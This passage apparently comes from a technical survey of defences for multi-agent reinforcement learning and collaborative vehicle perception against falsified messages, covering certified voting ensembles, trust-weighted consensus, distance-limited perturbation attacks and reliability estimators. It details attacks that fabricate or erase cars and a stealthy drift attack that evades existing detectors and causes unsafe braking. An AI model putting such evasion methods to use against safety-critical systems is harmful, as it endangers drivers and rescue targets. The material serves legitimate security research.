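Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions in the certified range, and ε_P is the largest total absolute difference in next-state probabilities between any two such actions. V_max is the largest absolute value of the expected total reward, and γ discounts later rewards as before. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so V_max can reach 100. If ε_R and ε_P are both 0.01, the permitted loss is 100, which is the most the agent could earn. In a simulator without randomness, two different accelerations normally lead to different positions with certainty, so ε_P takes its maximum value of 2 and the limit on the loss is useless.

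### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested AME on three simulated tasks and averaged the results over five random seeds.

In FoodCollector, nine agents search a flat world for food of their own colour. An agent loses half a point for each step it still has food to find, and another point when it touches poison. When it sees a teammate's food, it sends that teammate the location. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers, tell one another what their customers have ordered, and lose reward when their stock does not match demand. In the third task, nine agents look at different 5-by-5-pixel patches of a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit. They have five steps to move around and exchange messages before they classify the digit together. These agents learn what to send, whereas the researchers specified what agents send in the other two tasks.

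The simpler attackers follow fixed rules. In FoodCollector, the attacker randomly sets each component of a message to −1 or 1. In InventoryManager, it shuffles the demand figures, swaps the highest with the lowest, or reflects them around their average. All three tasks also include a learned attacker, trained against the finished policy.

The researchers compared AME with an undefended agent and with an adversarially trained agent, which took turns learning with an attacker that alters two messages. In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, they also measured the reward of an agent that receives no messages. False messages cannot affect an agent that ignores all messages, so a defence is worth having only if it earns more reward than that agent.

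Under the learned attackers, the undefended agent and the adversarially trained agent sometimes did worse than the agent that received no messages. Adversarial training protected the agent no better than having no defence. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent had trouble adapting because the team was large, the changes to messages were large, and the agent could not know which messages would be false.

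AME used k = 2, the largest value that the continuous condition allows for two false messages in these teams. With one or two false messages, its reward stayed close to its reward without an attack. With three, more than the guarantee covers, it still did better than the undefended and adversarially trained agents. In the image task, it kept classifying well even when six of the eight messages to each agent were random. This is consistent with the argument about kilometres 2 and 9, because that argument needs false messages that agree on a plausible alternative, and random messages rarely do.

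The experiments also confirmed the drawback of small groups. When the researchers increased the group size k, the agents earned more without an attack but became easier to mislead.

More surprisingly, AME still earned much more under attack than the undefended agent in FoodCollector when it used only one random pair of messages per step. Two of the eight messages were false, so 13 of the 28 possible pairs contained a false message, and 46% of AME's decisions depended on at least one. The undefended agent's input always included both false messages. Some of AME's robustness may therefore come from using so few messages at a time rather than from the vote.

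### A true report from one witness

The certificate does not guarantee that the winning action is good. Suppose that only drone 4 has seen the walker and that the other eight teammates truthfully report nothing. Drone 4's message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs. If those eight pairs vote for flying to the walker and the other 28 vote for continuing the search, drone 7 continues the search. The 28 votes are enough to certify this decision, and the certificate is correct because many pairs of genuine messages do support it. Drone 7 has disregarded the only sighting of the walker even though there is no attacker.

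Changing k does not solve this. Drone 4's message appears in k/9 of the groups, so k must be at least 5 for it to appear in more than half, but the continuous condition allows at most k = 4 even for a single false message. With discrete actions, drone 4's proposal could win if the other votes were spread over many directions, but it could never be certified. Any test that protects against one false message has to treat every group containing drone 4's message as possibly false.

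No other voting rule can avoid the problem. If drone 4 alone has seen the walker, drone 7 receives the same messages as when nobody has seen the walker and the attacker has invented drone 4's report. The earlier example, with the walker at kilometre 2 or 9, was the most favourable case for drone 7, because all nine messages depended on where the walker was. If only D of the messages differ between two situations, the attacker can make the situations look alike by altering about half of those D messages in each. Drone 7 can be sure of telling them apart only if

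D ≥ 2C + 1.

With C = 2, this means five teammates must have seen the walker. The attacker can suppress two of their reports, and drone 7 needs the remaining three because two matching reports might both be false. AME gives the same count because a certificate needs 16 pairs, and three matching reports appear in 21 pairs while two appear in only 15. With C = 4, all nine teammates must have seen the walker. An honest majority is therefore enough only when every teammate has the relevant information. That will seldom be true in a search, where messages are most valuable when few agents know something.

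### Divided votes and unsafe medians

Honest messages can also disagree without anyone being a sole witness. Suppose the 21 clean pairs split 13 to 8 between north and north-east, and the attacker gets all 15 other pairs to vote south. South wins with 15 votes. Drone 7 can tell that the result is uncertified because 15 is below 16, but it still has to act. It could ignore all messages for that step, but the attacker could then cut it off from the team whenever its honest teammates were divided.

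Sun and colleagues suggest training several policies and switching to one with a larger k when the winning action has too few votes. Larger groups contain more information and may agree more often. But with C = 2, a certificate also requires more agreement as k grows, from 44% of the votes at k = 2 to 60% at k = 3. They stress that the condition describes the worst case and that AME did well in their tests without enforcing it.

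For continuous actions, the result can be dangerous even when the condition holds. Sun and colleagues give the example of clean groups that suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, where 45 should be safe too. But a steering direction between two safe ones may be unsafe. Suppose a pylon stands directly ahead, ten clean pairs suggest passing it on the left, and eleven suggest passing it on the right. If the attacker makes the other 15 pairs suggest flying straight on, the median is straight on, and drone 7 hits the pylon. The certificate still holds, because straight on lies between left and right. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that actions within the range may be unsafe in extreme cases, but drones and cars commonly have two ways around an obstacle.

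### Getting past one half

The argument about kilometres 2 and 9 assumes that drone 7 relies only on the messages and that the attacker can change them without limit. A receiver may do better if it has evidence from its own camera, if it can check signatures, or if the attacker can make only small changes. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) argues that assuming only a limited number of channels are affected is too restrictive for complex settings, and proposes a different kind of certificate.

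Identifying the false senders would also help, but doing so from the messages alone has the same limit. Sun and colleagues tried a check in which the agent works out what it would do from each message alone and measures how far that action is from the median. In a test over twenty episodes, two hacked agents stood out clearly from six honest ones. By their calculation, removing one of three false messages in a team of thirty would raise the largest allowed k from 5 to 8. If the check removed an honest message by mistake, however, only about 35% of the groups of eight would be clean. Because the check relies on the median, a false majority would make the honest agents look suspicious.

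Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, study the same task as LeBlanc and colleagues, agreement by repeated averaging. According to a classical result they cite, honest agents can always agree if and only if the number of malicious agents is less than half the network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. They tolerate more malicious agents than this by attaching a trust value to every transmission, based on evidence that does not depend on the message's content.

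The main example is a Wi-Fi signal. A receiver can measure how strongly a signal arrives from each direction, and transmissions from the same device produce very similar patterns. If drones 4 and 5 claim to be separate but their signals show the same pattern, one device is probably transmitting under both names. Earlier work had turned this comparison into a number, and the 2021 paper shows how a team can use such numbers, whatever their source.

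When agent i receives a transmission from neighbour j at time t, it obtains a trust value αᵢⱼ(t) between 0 and 1. The average must be above ½ for honest neighbours and below ½ for malicious ones, but single values can be misleading. The agent therefore adds them up:

βᵢⱼ(t) = Σₛ (αᵢⱼ(s) − ½), for s = 0 to t.

It trusts neighbour j as long as this total is not negative. Trusted neighbours get equal, capped weights in the average, and all others get zero. The agents may also collect trust values for some time before averaging.

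Many weak observations can together provide enough evidence to identify malicious agents. In the simulations, trust values average 0.55 for honest agents and 0.45 for malicious ones. In the noisiest setting, they are spread evenly within 0.3 of these averages, so a single value makes a malicious agent look honest 42% of the time. By a normal approximation, the chance of such a mistake falls to about 7% after 25 observations and about 0.02% after 150. After 150 observations of each teammate, a drone judging nine teammates, five of them hostile, would get all nine right about 99.8% of the time.

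This is how trust values get around the indistinguishability argument. Drone 7 may receive the same nine messages in both situations, but the totals will count against drones 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 in one situation and drones 1 to 4 in the other.

Yemini and colleagues prove that the honest agents' values converge with probability 1 however many malicious agents there are. The proof requires that the honest agents can reach one another without relying on malicious ones, and that the trust values are independent. Under these conditions, the probability of misjudging a neighbour shrinks so quickly that each agent makes only finitely many mistakes, and the malicious agents have no further influence after the last one. False values that entered the average before then can still shift the result, so the agents do better to wait before they start averaging.

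The simulations had 15 honest agents and up to 30 malicious ones, each connected to every honest agent. On this network, the classical limit allows at most two malicious agents. In one attack, the malicious agents all sent the highest permitted value. In another, they stayed close to the honest average and gradually pulled it to one side. Results were averaged over 500 runs. When the honest agents collected trust values for 150 steps before averaging, the final error was negligible in every setting, even with twice as many malicious agents as honest ones.

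The formal bound on the error is much weaker than these results. With the simulation's figures and 30 malicious agents, the theorem guarantees an error below 1 on a scale from −5 to 5, with 95% probability, only after about 3,500 observations. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that their basic bounds are loose and derive tighter ones for when the variance of the trust values is known.

How much this helps a real team depends on where the trust values come from. If the drones and their surroundings stay perfectly still, successive measurements may repeat the same error, so adding them up helps little. A team that has to act within seconds cannot wait for 150 measurements. The totals are also reliable only if the corruption stays fixed, because old evidence would be misleading if it moved. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that vary over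 time.

Compromised senders are probably harder still. The Wi-Fi method detects one device that uses several names, but if an attacker takes over five real drones, each transmits from its own position with its own radio. The Wi-Fi signal would therefore probably give them the same high trust values as honest drones. The theorem would still apply if some other measurement gave hacked drones an average trust value below ½.

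## How far can an altered message differ from the original?

An attacker who controls two of drone 7's nine messages may be able to rewrite both completely. Another attacker might alter all nine but change each number only slightly, so that nothing looks wrong. Researchers have studied both kinds of attacker, mostly in separate papers. A defence that works against one can fail completely against the other.

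Suppose a message is a list of d numbers. If m is the message a drone sent and m̂ is the message that arrives, the change is δ = m̂ − m. Researchers commonly measure its size in one of these ways:

- L∞ is the largest change to any one component: max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between m and m̂: √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L0 is the number of components that change at all, by whatever amount.

Take the message m = (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1).

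| Message that arrives | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.6, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| (0.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4 |

A limit of 0.1 on L∞ permits only the first of these alterations, and a limit of 1 on L0 permits only the second.

Drone 7's nine messages contain 36 such numbers. An attacker that can change every number by up to 0.1 can move the whole set by an L2 distance of at most 0.6. Rewriting a single message changes only four numbers, but it can move the set by up to 4 if each number can be anywhere between −1 and 1.

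Sun and colleagues relate their limit of C altered messages to L0 attacks. If each message has d components, an attacker within their limit changes at most dC components. But an attacker limited only to dC components can alter more than C messages. For example, an attacker that may change any eight components can rewrite two of drone 7's messages, or change one component in each of eight messages and leave only one message intact.

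### What "unlimited" allows

Even an unlimited alteration has to respect the message format. If each component can move by at most 2, as it can between −1 and 1, the L2 distance is at most

√(d × 2²) = 2√d.

If every component must lie between -1 and 1, the Euclidean distance between an altered message and the original is at most 4 for a message with four components and 20 for one with a hundred. The attacker can reach that maximum only if every component of the original is at -1 or 1, since a component at 0 can move by at most 1. The designer of the message format therefore limits even an "unlimited" alteration by choosing the number of components and their range.

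Tightening the format is a defence that works even if the attacker alters all nine messages, and the drones don't need to know which messages are false. Suppose the drones reject any report that moves the walker more than 100 metres from the same sender's previous report. If drone 4 has been reporting kilometre 2, an attacker needs at least 70 successive reports to move its estimate to kilometre 9. However, a drone that has just spotted the walker for the first time may need to correct its estimate by several kilometres, and the rule would reject that report too.

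A coarser format can exclude small changes. If drones may report only whole kilometres, every alteration that the receiver accepts moves the report by at least one kilometre, so an attacker restricted to shifts of 100 metres cannot make an accepted change. But a format with few valid messages limits only how far an alteration can be from the original, not how much it changes the meaning. If each message is a single bit that means "seen" or "not seen", the only possible alteration reverses the meaning.

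### Small changes to shared neural features

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of small changes to messages. Each agent's neural network turns its sensor data into a feature map, a grid of numbers from an intermediate stage of the network, and the agent sends this map to the others instead of sending positions. The receiver merges these maps with its own, and the rest of its network draws boxes around the objects it detects.

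The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, two to seven cameras view objects on a table from different sides, standing in for a fleet of drones. In the other, up to seven self-driving cars share data from LiDAR sensors, which measure distances with lasers. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the network misses objects or reports false ones. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps closely with a real object.

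One agent in each scene is hostile, and it may change each number in its feature map by at most 0.1, an L∞ limit. The white-box attacker can calculate which changes will cause the most errors. These are the results for the cars, where the number of agents includes the victim and the attacker:

| | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no attack | 82.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
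| Standard network, one attacker | 7.6 | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| Median merging, no attack | 82.1 | 87.1 | 90.8 |
| Median merging, one attacker | 12.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 |

In the camera task with two agents, the same kind of attack reduced the score from about 66 to below 1. Random changes of up to 0.1 had no effect in either task.

Calculated changes to a message can have a much larger effect than random changes within the same limit. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 message components, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each component can change by up to 0.1. An attacker that knows the weights can make every change push the total in the same direction, moving it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.06.

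Honest agents weaken the attack because each one reduces the attacker's weight in the merged map, though this may not be the only reason. In scenes where half the agents were attackers working together, the score was 7.6 with two agents in total, 28.3 with four and 35.1 with six. If only the attackers' share mattered, these scores should have been much closer together. Merging with a median instead of an average also helped, although it lowered the score slightly when nobody attacked.

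In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the victim's network trains a substitute, designs its changes for that, and hopes that they also work on the victim. The simplest version had almost no effect, reducing the cars' score only from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks trained for the same task may represent a scene differently, for example by storing the same features in a different order. When the attacker intercepted genuine feature maps and trained its substitute to produce similar ones, the score fell to 72.5, still far above the 7.6 that the white-box attacker achieved.

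Adversarial training worked very well. In scenes with four cars, a network trained against one attacker scored 90.0 when it faced one, but 75.3 when it faced three. A network trained against three scored at least 88.5 against any number up to three, and lost only 0.4 points when there was no attack. However, the training attacks used the same limit of 0.1 as the tests, and Tu and colleagues stress that the method requires knowing the threat model. Adversarial training did not help against the large changes in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

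### Invented and erased cars

A small change to a message can have a very noticeable effect. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) reran Tu and colleagues' attack in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, and it added an average of 56 false boxes per frame, some of them off the road. The rerun allowed changes larger than the original limit of 0.1, so the original attack might produce fewer false boxes.

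The researchers wanted an attacker that could create or erase one particular car. Their attacker is a compromised sender that may send any feature values within the normal range, which they measured in tests without attacks. In practice, this allows unlimited alteration. They saw no reason for a tighter limit because feature values have no obvious spatial meaning that a detector could check.

How well the attack works depends on what the cars share:

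| What the cars share | Creates a car | Erases a car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Boxes around detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

These are success rates over 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with one attacker among three to five connected cars. An attacker that can send only boxes can easily add one, but it cannot remove a box that an honest car reports. An attacker that sends feature maps can also make a real car disappear, because it can manipulate the merged data from which the victim detects objects. Sharing only boxes therefore protects strongly against erasure, but it gives no protection against invented cars and loses detail that helps honest cars detect objects.

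With raw LiDAR data, the attacker also has to obey the physics of the sensor. For instance, a laser beam cannot pass through one object and hit another behind it, and points should not be unnaturally dense. But these rules lower the attacker's success rate only slightly. When the attack created fake cars, a version that packed in extra points succeeded about four percentage points more often than one that followed the rules.

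The paper's defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection, compares maps shared between cars. Each car maps which areas of the road are free, occupied or unknown. The victim raises an alarm if it detects a car where an honest vehicle's map shows free road, or detects nothing where that map shows an obstacle. The paper's summary reports a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false alarms, but its detailed results for each attack range from 81% to 84%. The defence also detected the rerun of Tu and colleagues' attack in every frame.

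One honest car with a clear view is enough to reveal a contradiction. It is harder to tell which car is right, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote may not identify the attacker if honest cars are outnumbered. The check also fails in areas that no honest car can see. In their simulated data, the honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, developed a defence called ROBOSAC that compares the victim's results with and without its teammates. The victim picks s teammates at random, merges their messages with its own data and checks whether the result is close to what it detects alone. If not, it picks another group, and if no group passes within its budget of N attempts, it relies on its own sensors. When a share η of teammates is hostile, the chance that at least one group contains no attacker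 is

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ.

The victim needs up to 12 attempts to find a group of five honest teammates with 99% probability when 20% are hostile. The formula behind this number treats each pick as independent, which is too optimistic for small teams. If drone 7 has nine teammates, two of them hostile, the formula gives 14 attempts for a group of five. The correct number is 26, because drone 7 cannot pick the same honest teammate twice in the same group.

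The threshold for "close" is also hard to set, because a strict one rejects reports of things that only the teammates can see. *CP-Guard* (2024) describes a similar method that works even when the share of attackers is not known in advance. *CP-Guard+* (2025) checks the feature maps instead of the receiver's final detections.

### Why an attacker might keep its changes small

These checks give an attacker a reason to make small changes. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents an attack that moves a real car's apparent position by up to half a metre per frame, so that the car seems to drift into or out of the victim's lane. The attack does not create or erase any cars.

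The 2023 comparison of road maps ignores contradictions smaller than about 2.7 square metres. It would therefore miss a four-metre car that appears half a metre too far to one side, which covers only two square metres of road that should be free. Other checks add up the differences across a whole feature map. The attack changes only about 50 of some 140,000 locations in the map, so even large changes there have little effect on the total. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. A defence that examined only the features around objects relevant to the victim's driving detected between 58% and 84%, with 5% false alarms.

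An error of half a metre in another car's position rarely matters in one frame, but the victim's software uses successive positions to predict where that car is going. In a driving simulator, the attack made the victim brake unnecessarily in 75% of the scenarios in which a car seemed to drift into its lane. Making an approaching car seem to move away increased the risk of collision in 40% of scenarios. Limiting the error per frame is therefore a weak safeguard if the attacker can shift the car's apparent position in the same direction every time.

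In this attack, "small" refers to the apparent movement of the car. The changes to individual feature values need not be small, so an L∞ limit on the message might exclude them. Whether an attacker benefits from staying within a distance limit depends on what the receiver can check. The receiver can't check the distance because it never sees the original message. If an attacker changes "kilometre 2" to "kilometre 9", Drone 7 can only judge whether "kilometre 9" is plausible. A learned detector such as the one Yu and colleagues use has the same limitation.

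Signatures also remove the reason for making small changes in transit, because they make changing one digit as easy to detect as replacing the whole message. A compromised sender only has to keep its content plausible, and perhaps not even that if it needs to deceive the recipient only once.

### Certificates within a distance limit

Tu and colleagues measured how well networks withstood particular attacks, but a certificate has to cover every change within the limit. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* presents CroMAC, a method for providing such certificates. It assumes that the attacker may alter every message at every step, but may not change any component by more than ε. Without that limit, the attacker could replace everything the agent receives, and no defence could recover any information from the messages.

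CroMAC uses interval bound propagation, which calculates how far each result inside a network can move when its inputs move by at most ε. Suppose drone 7 rates each possible action by a weighted sum of message components, and the absolute values of each action's weights add up to 1.4. It rates flying north at 3.0 and flying south at 2.6. If ε = 0.1, each rating can change by at most 0.14, so north stays at 2.86 or higher, south stays at 2.74 or lower, and no attack within the limit can change the choice. If ε = 0.2, north might fall to 2.72 and south might rise to 2.88, so the choice is not guaranteed to stay the same.

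A real network has many layers, and the agent has to combine all its messages first. CroMAC therefore splits the problem in two:

1. During training in a simulator, a network compresses the complete state of the environment into a short list of numbers. The agent learns to rate actions from this list, and training penalises any overlap between the range of the best action's rating and the ranges of the others when the numbers in the list change slightly.
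2. Another network learns to produce approximately the same list from the messages and the agent's own history. In deployment the agent uses this version, because it can't see the complete state.

The weak point is the connection between the two steps. The bounds apply to changes in the list, and the paper describes the resulting guarantee for the messages as implicit. How much a change to the messages can affect the list depends partly on a factor κ, which the researchers tune by experiment. If the second network approximates the list badly in some situation, the bounds may not apply to what the agent does. CroMAC is therefore better described as training guided by certificates than as a proof about every altered message.

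Its experiments covered several cooperative games, including two maps from the strategy game *StarCraft*. The attacks used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates the most harmful direction to shift each component and shifts them all at once, within the limit ε.

### Why neither guarantee covers the other

A guarantee for small changes does not protect against replacement. In the example with ratings of 3.0 and 2.6, an attacker that can move every component by 2 can move each rating by up to 2.8, far more than the 0.4 between them. CroMAC's way of combining messages may make this worse. Its network estimates the list separately from each message, along with a variance that indicates how uncertain the estimate is, and gives more weight to estimates with a low variance. Suppose eight genuine messages and the agent's own history each have a variance of 1, and the attacker finds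 a ninth message to which the network assigns a variance of 0.01. That message then gets about 92% of the weight. Small changes to a genuine message might never give it that much weight.

Sun and colleagues give other examples of alterations that a small distance limit does not cover, such as sticking a patch on an image or replacing a word in a sentence.

A defence that allows C arbitrary messages, such as the Ablated Message Ensemble, gives no guarantee if the attacker changes every message slightly. Suppose the drones fly west if the walker is below kilometre 5 and east otherwise. The walker is at kilometre 5.2, all nine teammates report this correctly, and the attacker lowers every report by 0.3. All 36 pairs of messages now produce a vote for west. This unanimous vote easily passes the test for a certified action, but the test is valid only if some pairs are unaltered, and the attacker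 has altered every pair.

A designer could combine the two limits. Suppose the policy that handles each pair makes the same choice when messages change by up to ε, and the attacker replaces two messages and changes the others by at most ε. The 21 pairs without a replaced message then vote as they would have on the genuine messages, so counting votes works as before. The agent would have to calculate bounds for many pairs at every step, and divided votes would be as much of a problem as they are without the small changes.

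### Messages that resist noise

Designers can choose an encoding that small changes do not easily distort, instead of changing how the receiver processes messages. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hyperdimensional symbolic messages, which represent each concept as a long list of random numbers called a hypervector.

The method works because long random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two unrelated vectors with 256 components typically have a similarity of about 0.06, where identical vectors score 1. Adding random noise as large as the vector itself still leaves it with a similarity of about 0.7 to the original. A receiver can therefore usually recognise a concept by finding the closest entry in a dictionary.

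An agent composes a message with two operations. Binding connects concepts, such as "position" and "kilometre 2", and produces a vector unlike either of them. Bundling adds vectors together so that the result stays similar to each. To describe an object, the agent can bind each attribute to its value and bundle the results. It can then bind each description to its object's identity and bundle all the objects into a single message. To read the walker's position, a receiver reverses the binding for "walker" and "position" and looks for the value most similar to the result.

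Song and colleagues tested this on four groups of cooperative games, using random noise and two attacks that calculate harmful changes, FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several smaller steps and pulls the message back if its L2 distance from the original exceeds a limit.

The strongest random noise had a standard deviation of 2φ, where φ is the average of the messages' largest components. If all components lie between −φ and φ, this noise moves a message by about 2φ√d, as far as the most extreme replacement within that range. Yet the messages stayed informative. The researchers checked whether similar observations still produced similar messages, using a correlation that is 1 if the order of similarities is the same for both. In one food-gathering task, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.62 with hyperdimensional messages and from 0.86 to 0.44 with ordinary neural ones.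 A replacement that moves a message equally far could contain a precise false claim, so distance is clearly a poor guide to how much a message misleads.

The results against calculated changes varied more. In one version of Hallway, a simple coordination task, the strongest FGSM attack reduced the success rate with hyperdimensional messages from 100% to 92.7%, while CroMAC's fell from 99.3% to zero. On one *StarCraft* map, the new method's success rate fell from 67.2% to 18.6%. In two of the PGD tests, a rival system that included the Ablated Message Ensemble scored slightly higher than the new method, although the differences were within the variation between runs.

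PGD did less damage than FGSM in these tests, although it is usually the stronger attack. This is probably because PGD had a tighter limit on how far it could move the message. The paper's formula appears to keep PGD within an L2 distance of φ from the original, while an FGSM attack that shifts each of 256 components by half of φ moves the message a distance of 8φ.

None of these tests replaced a message with a well-formed false one. The encoding offers no obvious protection against false messages, because every drone needs the dictionary to compose its own messages. A compromised drone 4 can encode the false report "walker at kilometre 9", and drone 7 will decode it without error.

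## Can a receiver judge a message by what it already knows?

If drone 7 has just searched kilometre 9 and seen nobody, it should doubt even a well-formed report that the walker is there. Yu and colleagues build a defence on contradictions like this. In their example, an agent is sent to coordinates (1,1), which it has already searched. An attacker that can rewrite a message completely can do more harm than one limited to small changes, but a large change is also more likely to contradict something the receiver has seen. The receiver can use its own observations as evidence because this attacker cannot change them.

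The strength of that evidence depends on the observation. Suppose that 30% of the sighting reports drone 7 receives are false, and that its camera misses a walker directly below it one time in ten (both numbers are invented). Drone 7 has searched the reported spot and seen nobody. If the report is true, the chance of seeing nobody was 0.1. If it is false, the chance was 1. The probability that the report is true therefore falls from 70% to

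(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 19%.

The probability falls less if the walker could have moved since the search. If drone 7 has never been near the reported spot, its observations provide almost no evidence about the report, and the probability stays at about 70%.

### Weighting each message

Yu and colleagues call their approach active defence, in contrast to what they call passive defences, which take in all messages equally and try to reach a safe decision from the mixture. Their system, Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication (ADMAC), reduces the influence of doubtful messages rather than deleting them. A useful message contains something the receiver does not know, so the receiver can rarely be certain that it is false, and Yu and colleagues saw no good way to choose a cut-off for deletion.

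At each step, an agent does the following:

1. It updates its memory hᵢ, a list of numbers, using its new observation oᵢ.
2. From this memory, a network calculates a base preference B(hᵢ), which has one number for each possible action.
3. For each message mⱼ, another network calculates a message preference P(oᵢ, mⱼ), again with one number per action.
4. A reliability estimator takes the memory, the observation and the message, and gives the message a weight wᵢⱼ between 0 and 1.
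5. The agent adds everything up: vᵢ = B(hᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ P(oᵢ, mⱼ).
6. It turns the totals into probabilities, choosing action k with probability e^(vᵢ[k]) divided by the sum of such terms over all actions.

In this invented example, drone 7 can fly north, east or west, and it has already searched the ground to the east. It receives three messages. Drone 4's message falsely places the walker in the east, and the other two are genuine.

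| | Weight | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base preference | | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drone 2's message | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Drone 4's message (false) | 0.05 | −2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Drone 5's message | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Total if every weight were 1 | | 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Resulting probability | | 8% | 92% | under 1% |
| Total with the weights shown | | 2.2 | −0.75 | −0.45 |
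| Resulting probability | | 89% | 5% | 6% |

The memory in the first step takes in observations but no messages. A false message can therefore directly affect only the decision it arrives for, unless the attacker repeats it. The same is true of genuine messages. If drone 4 reports a real sighting once, drone 7 can use it for one decision and then has no record of it, so drone 4 must keep reporting.

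Because the preferences simply add up, Yu and colleagues can prove that including a message always makes its favourite action more likely, and that a higher weight increases this effect. Let aₖ be the total preference for action k without the message, and bₖ the message's own preference for it. The probability of the message's favourite action, f, is then

1 / Σₖ e^(w(bₖ − b_f)) e^(aₖ − a_f).

No bₖ is larger than b_f, so raising w makes the sum smaller and the probability larger. Lowering the weight therefore always weakens the message, but the proof doesn't limit how large the message's preferences can be. If the preferences in drone 4's message were ten times as large, drone 7 would fly east with probability 42%, even with the weight at 0.05. ADMAC has no certificate like the Ablated Message Ensemble's.

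### "Reliable" does not mean genuine

To train the estimator, Yu and colleagues label messages as reliable or unreliable. They first find the action the agent would most probably choose if nobody had altered any messages. They then label a message reliable if its preference value for that action is higher than its average preference value over all actions. The label does not depend on whether the attacker altered the message.

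An altered message that happens to favour the best action therefore counts as reliable, and a genuine message that does not favour it counts as unreliable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but define reliability this way because communication is meant to help agents finish their task, and a false message that leads to the right action does no harm.

The rule is lenient. If north is the best action and a message has preferences of 1 for north, 2 for east and −3 for west, the message counts as reliable because 1 is above the average of 0, even though east has the highest preference. The labels also depend on the agent's policy being good. If the agent tends to make a poor choice even with honest messages, the estimator learns to favour messages that support that choice.

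The agents first learn their task without an attacker. The researchers then fix the agents' policies and collect about 300,000 examples from their runs. They replace some messages with random ones and shift others in the direction that most reduces the chance that the receiver chooses the best action. The researchers use the resulting decisions only to label the examples, and the agents do not carry them out. Finally, the estimator learns to predict the label from the receiver's memory, its observation and the message.

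### Tests with five agents

Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on three simulated tasks, each with five agents:

- Food Collector is a five-agent version of the food-gathering task that Sun and colleagues used.
- In Predator Prey, all agents have to reach one stationary prey on a 10-by-10 grid, seeing only the squares next to them.
- In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, so it has to guide its teammates there.

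The attacks added random noise to messages, replaced a message with the most harmful of ten random ones, or used the two gradient methods from the previous section, FGSM and PGD. FGSM moved each message component by 1 and PGD by at most 1.5, although the message format allows changes of up to 2.

The researchers compared ADMAC with three alternatives by the average number of steps needed to finish a task, over 500 runs for each of five trained models. Targeted Multi-Agent Communication (TARMAC) has no defence, but its agents learn how much attention to give each message. Agents with adversarial training needed fewer steps than TARMAC under strong attacks and slightly more without an attack. The Ablated Message Ensemble gave some protection but did badly without an attack. Yu and colleagues attribute this poor result to its reliance on consensus, which leaves out what only one agent knows.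 ADMAC had the best overall results, and in Predator Prey it beat TARMAC even without an attack.

The published results are curves without a table of values, but the paper does give the estimator's accuracy when the attacker alters 30% of messages:

| Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Food Collector | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Predator Prey | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Treasure Hunt | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Recall is the share of cases the estimator finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct. If these figures refer to reliable messages, the estimator in Treasure Hunt wrongly marked down about a fifth of them, and about a quarter of the messages it passed were unreliable.

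Yu and colleagues also tested the system without the estimator. This version did as well as TARMAC when there was no attack and was sometimes slightly more robust under attack, so most of the protection comes from the estimator. The agents did best of all with an imaginary estimator that assigned every label correctly, which the researchers take as support for their definition of reliability. But assigning those labels correctly requires knowing the best action in advance. An estimator that passes only messages favouring that action would help the agents even if every message were random, so this result shows little about the value of detecting false messages.

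Later work has not settled how ADMAC compares with other defences. Song and colleagues discuss it as one of several methods that identify malicious messages, but they did not test it. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the Ablated Message Ensemble again, but not ADMAC. They added the ensemble to two existing communication methods on four tasks, and it slightly improved the success rate in all eight cases when there was no attack. Yu and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because their tasks depend more on information that only one agent has.

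### Other evidence about a message

A receiver can also look for signs of tampering in the message itself. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) uses a detector to estimate the probability that each message is malicious, and a second network, the reconstructor, to try to restore the messages that the detector flags. The detector takes only the messages as input, not the receiver's observations, so it can learn what an attacker's messages typically look like but cannot detect that drone 7 has already searched kilometre 9.

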